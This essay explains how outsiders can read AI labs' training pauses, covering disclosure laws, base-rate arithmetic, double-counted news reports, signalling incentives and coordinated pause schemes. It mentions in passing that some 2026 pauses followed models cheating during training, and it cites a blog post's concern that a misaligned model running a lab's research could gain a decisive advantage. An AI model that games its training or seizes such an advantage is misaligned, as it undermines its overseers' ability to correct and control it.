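California, New York and the European Union have each written rules that give governments some of this information. The table summarises the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rules | Models covered | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties limited to companies earning over $500 million a year | The company's safety framework, and a report with each release that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
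| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Models posing "systemic risk", by default those above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | The company's safety framework, a report on each model with its evaluations, and reports of serious incidents |

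Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to test these models and assess their risks whether or not they sign the code. New York's law imposes no duties until January, so it doesn't require labs to hand over anything in December.

California's quarterly summaries come closest to revealing private results, because they cover models that a company uses internally and may never release. But they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so rivals and forecasters can't read them, and they need not contain the test scores. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. It argues that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious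 incidents.

None of the three sets of rules requires a lab to announce a pause, so a government that wants to know about one has to ask the lab or infer it from a gap in the lab's reports.

The size thresholds leave another gap. On 4 December Anthropic said it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based only on that number could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that relying on the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which it expects would affect its own models more than most competitors'. Until California changes its law, officials there may depend on what labs volunteer about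 some of the most advanced models.

### How often labs pause

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the lab had detected dangerous capabilities (*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*). The answer was no for all three. Yet in a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

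The question was open for 15 months and covered three labs, which makes 45 lab-months without a pause. A common rule for events that have never happened is to add one imaginary lab-month with the event and one without. That gives 1 pause in 47 lab-months, or about 2% per lab per month.

Someone who relied on that figure in 2026 would have been badly surprised. Between January and November, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five interruptions or delays to training on safety grounds:

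- Anthropic's February decision to throw away three days of training
- OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in
- Anthropic's pause in its higher-risk training environments
- OpenAI's hold on its largest training run
- Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay

Five pauses or slowdowns in 22 lab-months is a rate of about 23% per lab per month. But few of them would clearly have counted under the wording of the Metaculus question, since most followed an incident, cheating during training or a general wish for better security. If only OpenAI's slowdown over Astra's hacking ability qualifies, the rate is about 5%. Because the rate depends so much on the definition, forecasters should decide what counts as a pause before they look up how often pauses happen.

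The "no" for 2023 and 2024 means only that nobody heard of a pause. Anthropic's February interruption became public only six months later, and a similar one in 2024 could easily have stayed secret, so the true base rate for those years may be above zero.

A base rate can also limit how much anyone should infer from a pause. The probability of alarming results after a pause can't be higher than:

maximum = chance of alarming results beforehand ÷ overall frequency of pauses

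Suppose a forecaster thinks 10% of new models produce alarming results, but labs pause more than a third of new models. Even if labs always pause after alarming results, most pauses must have other causes, so a pause can raise the forecaster's estimate that a model produced alarming results to no more than 30%. With the inputs in the worked example, labs would pause about 10.5% of the time. If they continue to pause as often as they did in 2026, the 5% figure will probably be too low.

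### One event, many reports

In the worked example, a pause with no public incident is 12 times as likely after alarming results as after other results. Someone who reads about the pause in two articles and treats them as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 12 twice and put the probability of alarming results at 94% instead of 57%. With three articles, the figure is 99.5%.

Forecasters could easily have counted OpenAI's two-week pause more than once, because the company explained it in both August and September. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had also reported on 30 July that, according to Sam Altman, the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. A forecaster who had read that article should have updated only on the details that the August announcement added. To avoid double counting, forecasters can keep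 a list of events and their dates, and file each new article under the event it describes.

Agreement among forecasters can mislead in a similar way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of how much computing power the company used to train its models had typically been too high. McCandlish made the same point on the same day, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and others then reported it, but all of this was one disclosure by one company.

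The estimates it corrected also weren't independent, because outsiders have to work backwards from much the same public information, including the price of using a model and the performance of the chips. If they share a wrong assumption, averaging their answers doesn't remove the error. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov revised one such estimate after Anthropic's statement, in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and now thought 25,000 more likely. He also pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, might still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

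Such errors affect how outsiders interpret a pause, because outsiders often guess a lab's private results from their estimate of its computing power. If Anthropic built its released models with less computing power than they thought, it gets more capability from each chip than they assumed. Forecasters who lower their estimate of Anthropic's computing power without raising their estimate of its efficiency will underestimate the next model.

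Labs could spare forecasters some of this work by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

### When labs anticipate the reaction

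Labs care how outsiders will interpret a pause, which the worked example so far doesn't account for. If outsiders settle on a particular interpretation, labs' decisions will change.

If people start to treat pauses as proof that a lab has an exceptionally powerful model, pausing will impress investors and customers. Labs with ordinary results might then pause more often, say 30% of the time instead of 5%. Pauses would lose most of their value as evidence, and a pause with no public incident would raise the chance of alarming results to only 18%.

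If people treat pauses as a sign of weakness, labs will avoid them. Suppose labs now pause 20% of the time after alarming results and 1% of the time after others. A pause becomes stronger evidence of alarming results, raising their estimated probability to 69%. But four-fifths of the labs with alarming results carry on, and the estimate when there is no pause rises from 4.5% to 8.2%. Treating pauses as weakness is the more dangerous mistake because it discourages needed precautions.

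Rosenstock (2023) explains in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a signal's meaning depends on how senders and receivers use it, and that it can lose that meaning once people attach rewards to it. Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A lab can easily describe a pause as a safety measure, but it would struggle to fake results that outside evaluators have checked.

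In 2026, labs were already under some pressure to present their pauses as proactive. Nolan quoted Roon, a popular commentator on AI, who welcomed the summer's pauses but hoped that labs would act "proactively" next time. Three months later, Anthropic presented its six-week delay as proactive. The delay may well have been proactive, but a lab that knows people prefer proactive pauses has a reason to describe its pauses that way.

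Audiences may also interpret the same pause differently. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the country is serious about an international agreement. Chinese officials might instead conclude that an American lab had built something alarming and that they should hurry.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why even a sincere signal of this kind may fail. They study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its present behaviour may be poor evidence of what it would do with much more power, and its leaders or their aims may change. An aggressive country could also act with restraint until it had the advantage. The same doubts apply to a lab. A two-week pause in 2026 is evidence about the company's current leaders and the money now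 at stake, but weaker evidence about what the company would do if it were about to win the whole market.

### Notified and coordinated pauses

Labs would find it harder to pause for effect if they agreed on the rules beforehand. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme in 2023. When a lab's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, the lab pauses, and the other labs are told and pause similar work. The lab investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when it meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett think this threshold should perhaps be higher than the one for pausing.

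Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which labs pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, let a single auditor test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. They find the single auditor particularly promising, because everyone would face the same tests and the auditor could notify the other labs. They are less keen on voluntary pauses, which nobody can enforce. Labs that agree directly with one another to stop work might break competition law, although Alaga and Schuett think separate agreements with a third party could avoid this.

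Outsiders would have to interpret pauses differently under such a scheme. Suppose five labs take part, each has a 10% chance of failing its tests, and all five stop if any one fails. There is a 41% chance that they all stop, and when they do, the chance that a particular lab failed is only 24%. If the auditor names the lab and the danger, outsiders can stop guessing, but rivals also learn what is possible. The auditor could tell the public less than it tells the labs and the government.

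A coordinated scheme also gives labs a new motive to pause. Alaga and Schuett note that if different auditors test different labs, a lab that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. A pause would then be evidence of a weak model, though most people would infer a strong one.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan explains that each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If a lab stopped at such a limit, outsiders would know roughly how capable its model was and wouldn't have to infer that the model had done something alarming. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For instance, it doesn't measure what a model gains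 from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, was less specific, asking only for the US government's help in making a slowdown possible. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but any lab that slows down alone loses.

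The letter was weak evidence that people with access to private results were frightened. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, in a passage quoted by The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But they risked little by signing, especially after Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter, and they were partly responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. OpenAI, in an endorsement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future". Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs for talking so much about doom.

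### The gap between public and private models

A lab that delays only the release of a model can leave outsiders knowing less about the state of AI. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in mid-2026, argues that labs shouldn't delay releases unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. While a model stays private, as Mythos Preview did, the lab can use it to build a better one, and the rest of the world prepares for weaker technology than already exists.

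Most outsiders also use public models to guess what the private ones can do. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, someone who judges a lab by a model that is four months out of date will underestimate the length of tasks the lab's latest model can complete by a factor of about 1.8. A release delay can therefore be good evidence of private results but also make it harder for outsiders to learn what comes next.

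The post's main concern is that a misaligned AI, or a few people who control a powerful one, could gain a decisive advantage while a model is still private. Once a company lets a misaligned model run its AI research, testing the next model before release may be too late. Wider access would let more people study the technology and notice problems. The post argues that sharing a model with a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of these benefits.

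There are good arguments against early release. It also gives criminals access, and the post accepts that delays probably reduce misuse in the short term. Competitors can use a released model to speed up their research or train their models on its answers. The post treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, though it tentatively concludes that the benefits are larger. The case for early release is weakest for models that could help many people cause serious harm before anyone has built defences.

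Labs could narrow the gap without releasing a dangerous model early. They could publish its test results while holding it back, or delay their own use of it. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will try the second approach, waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the work, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of all leading labs, would postpone it by about two months.
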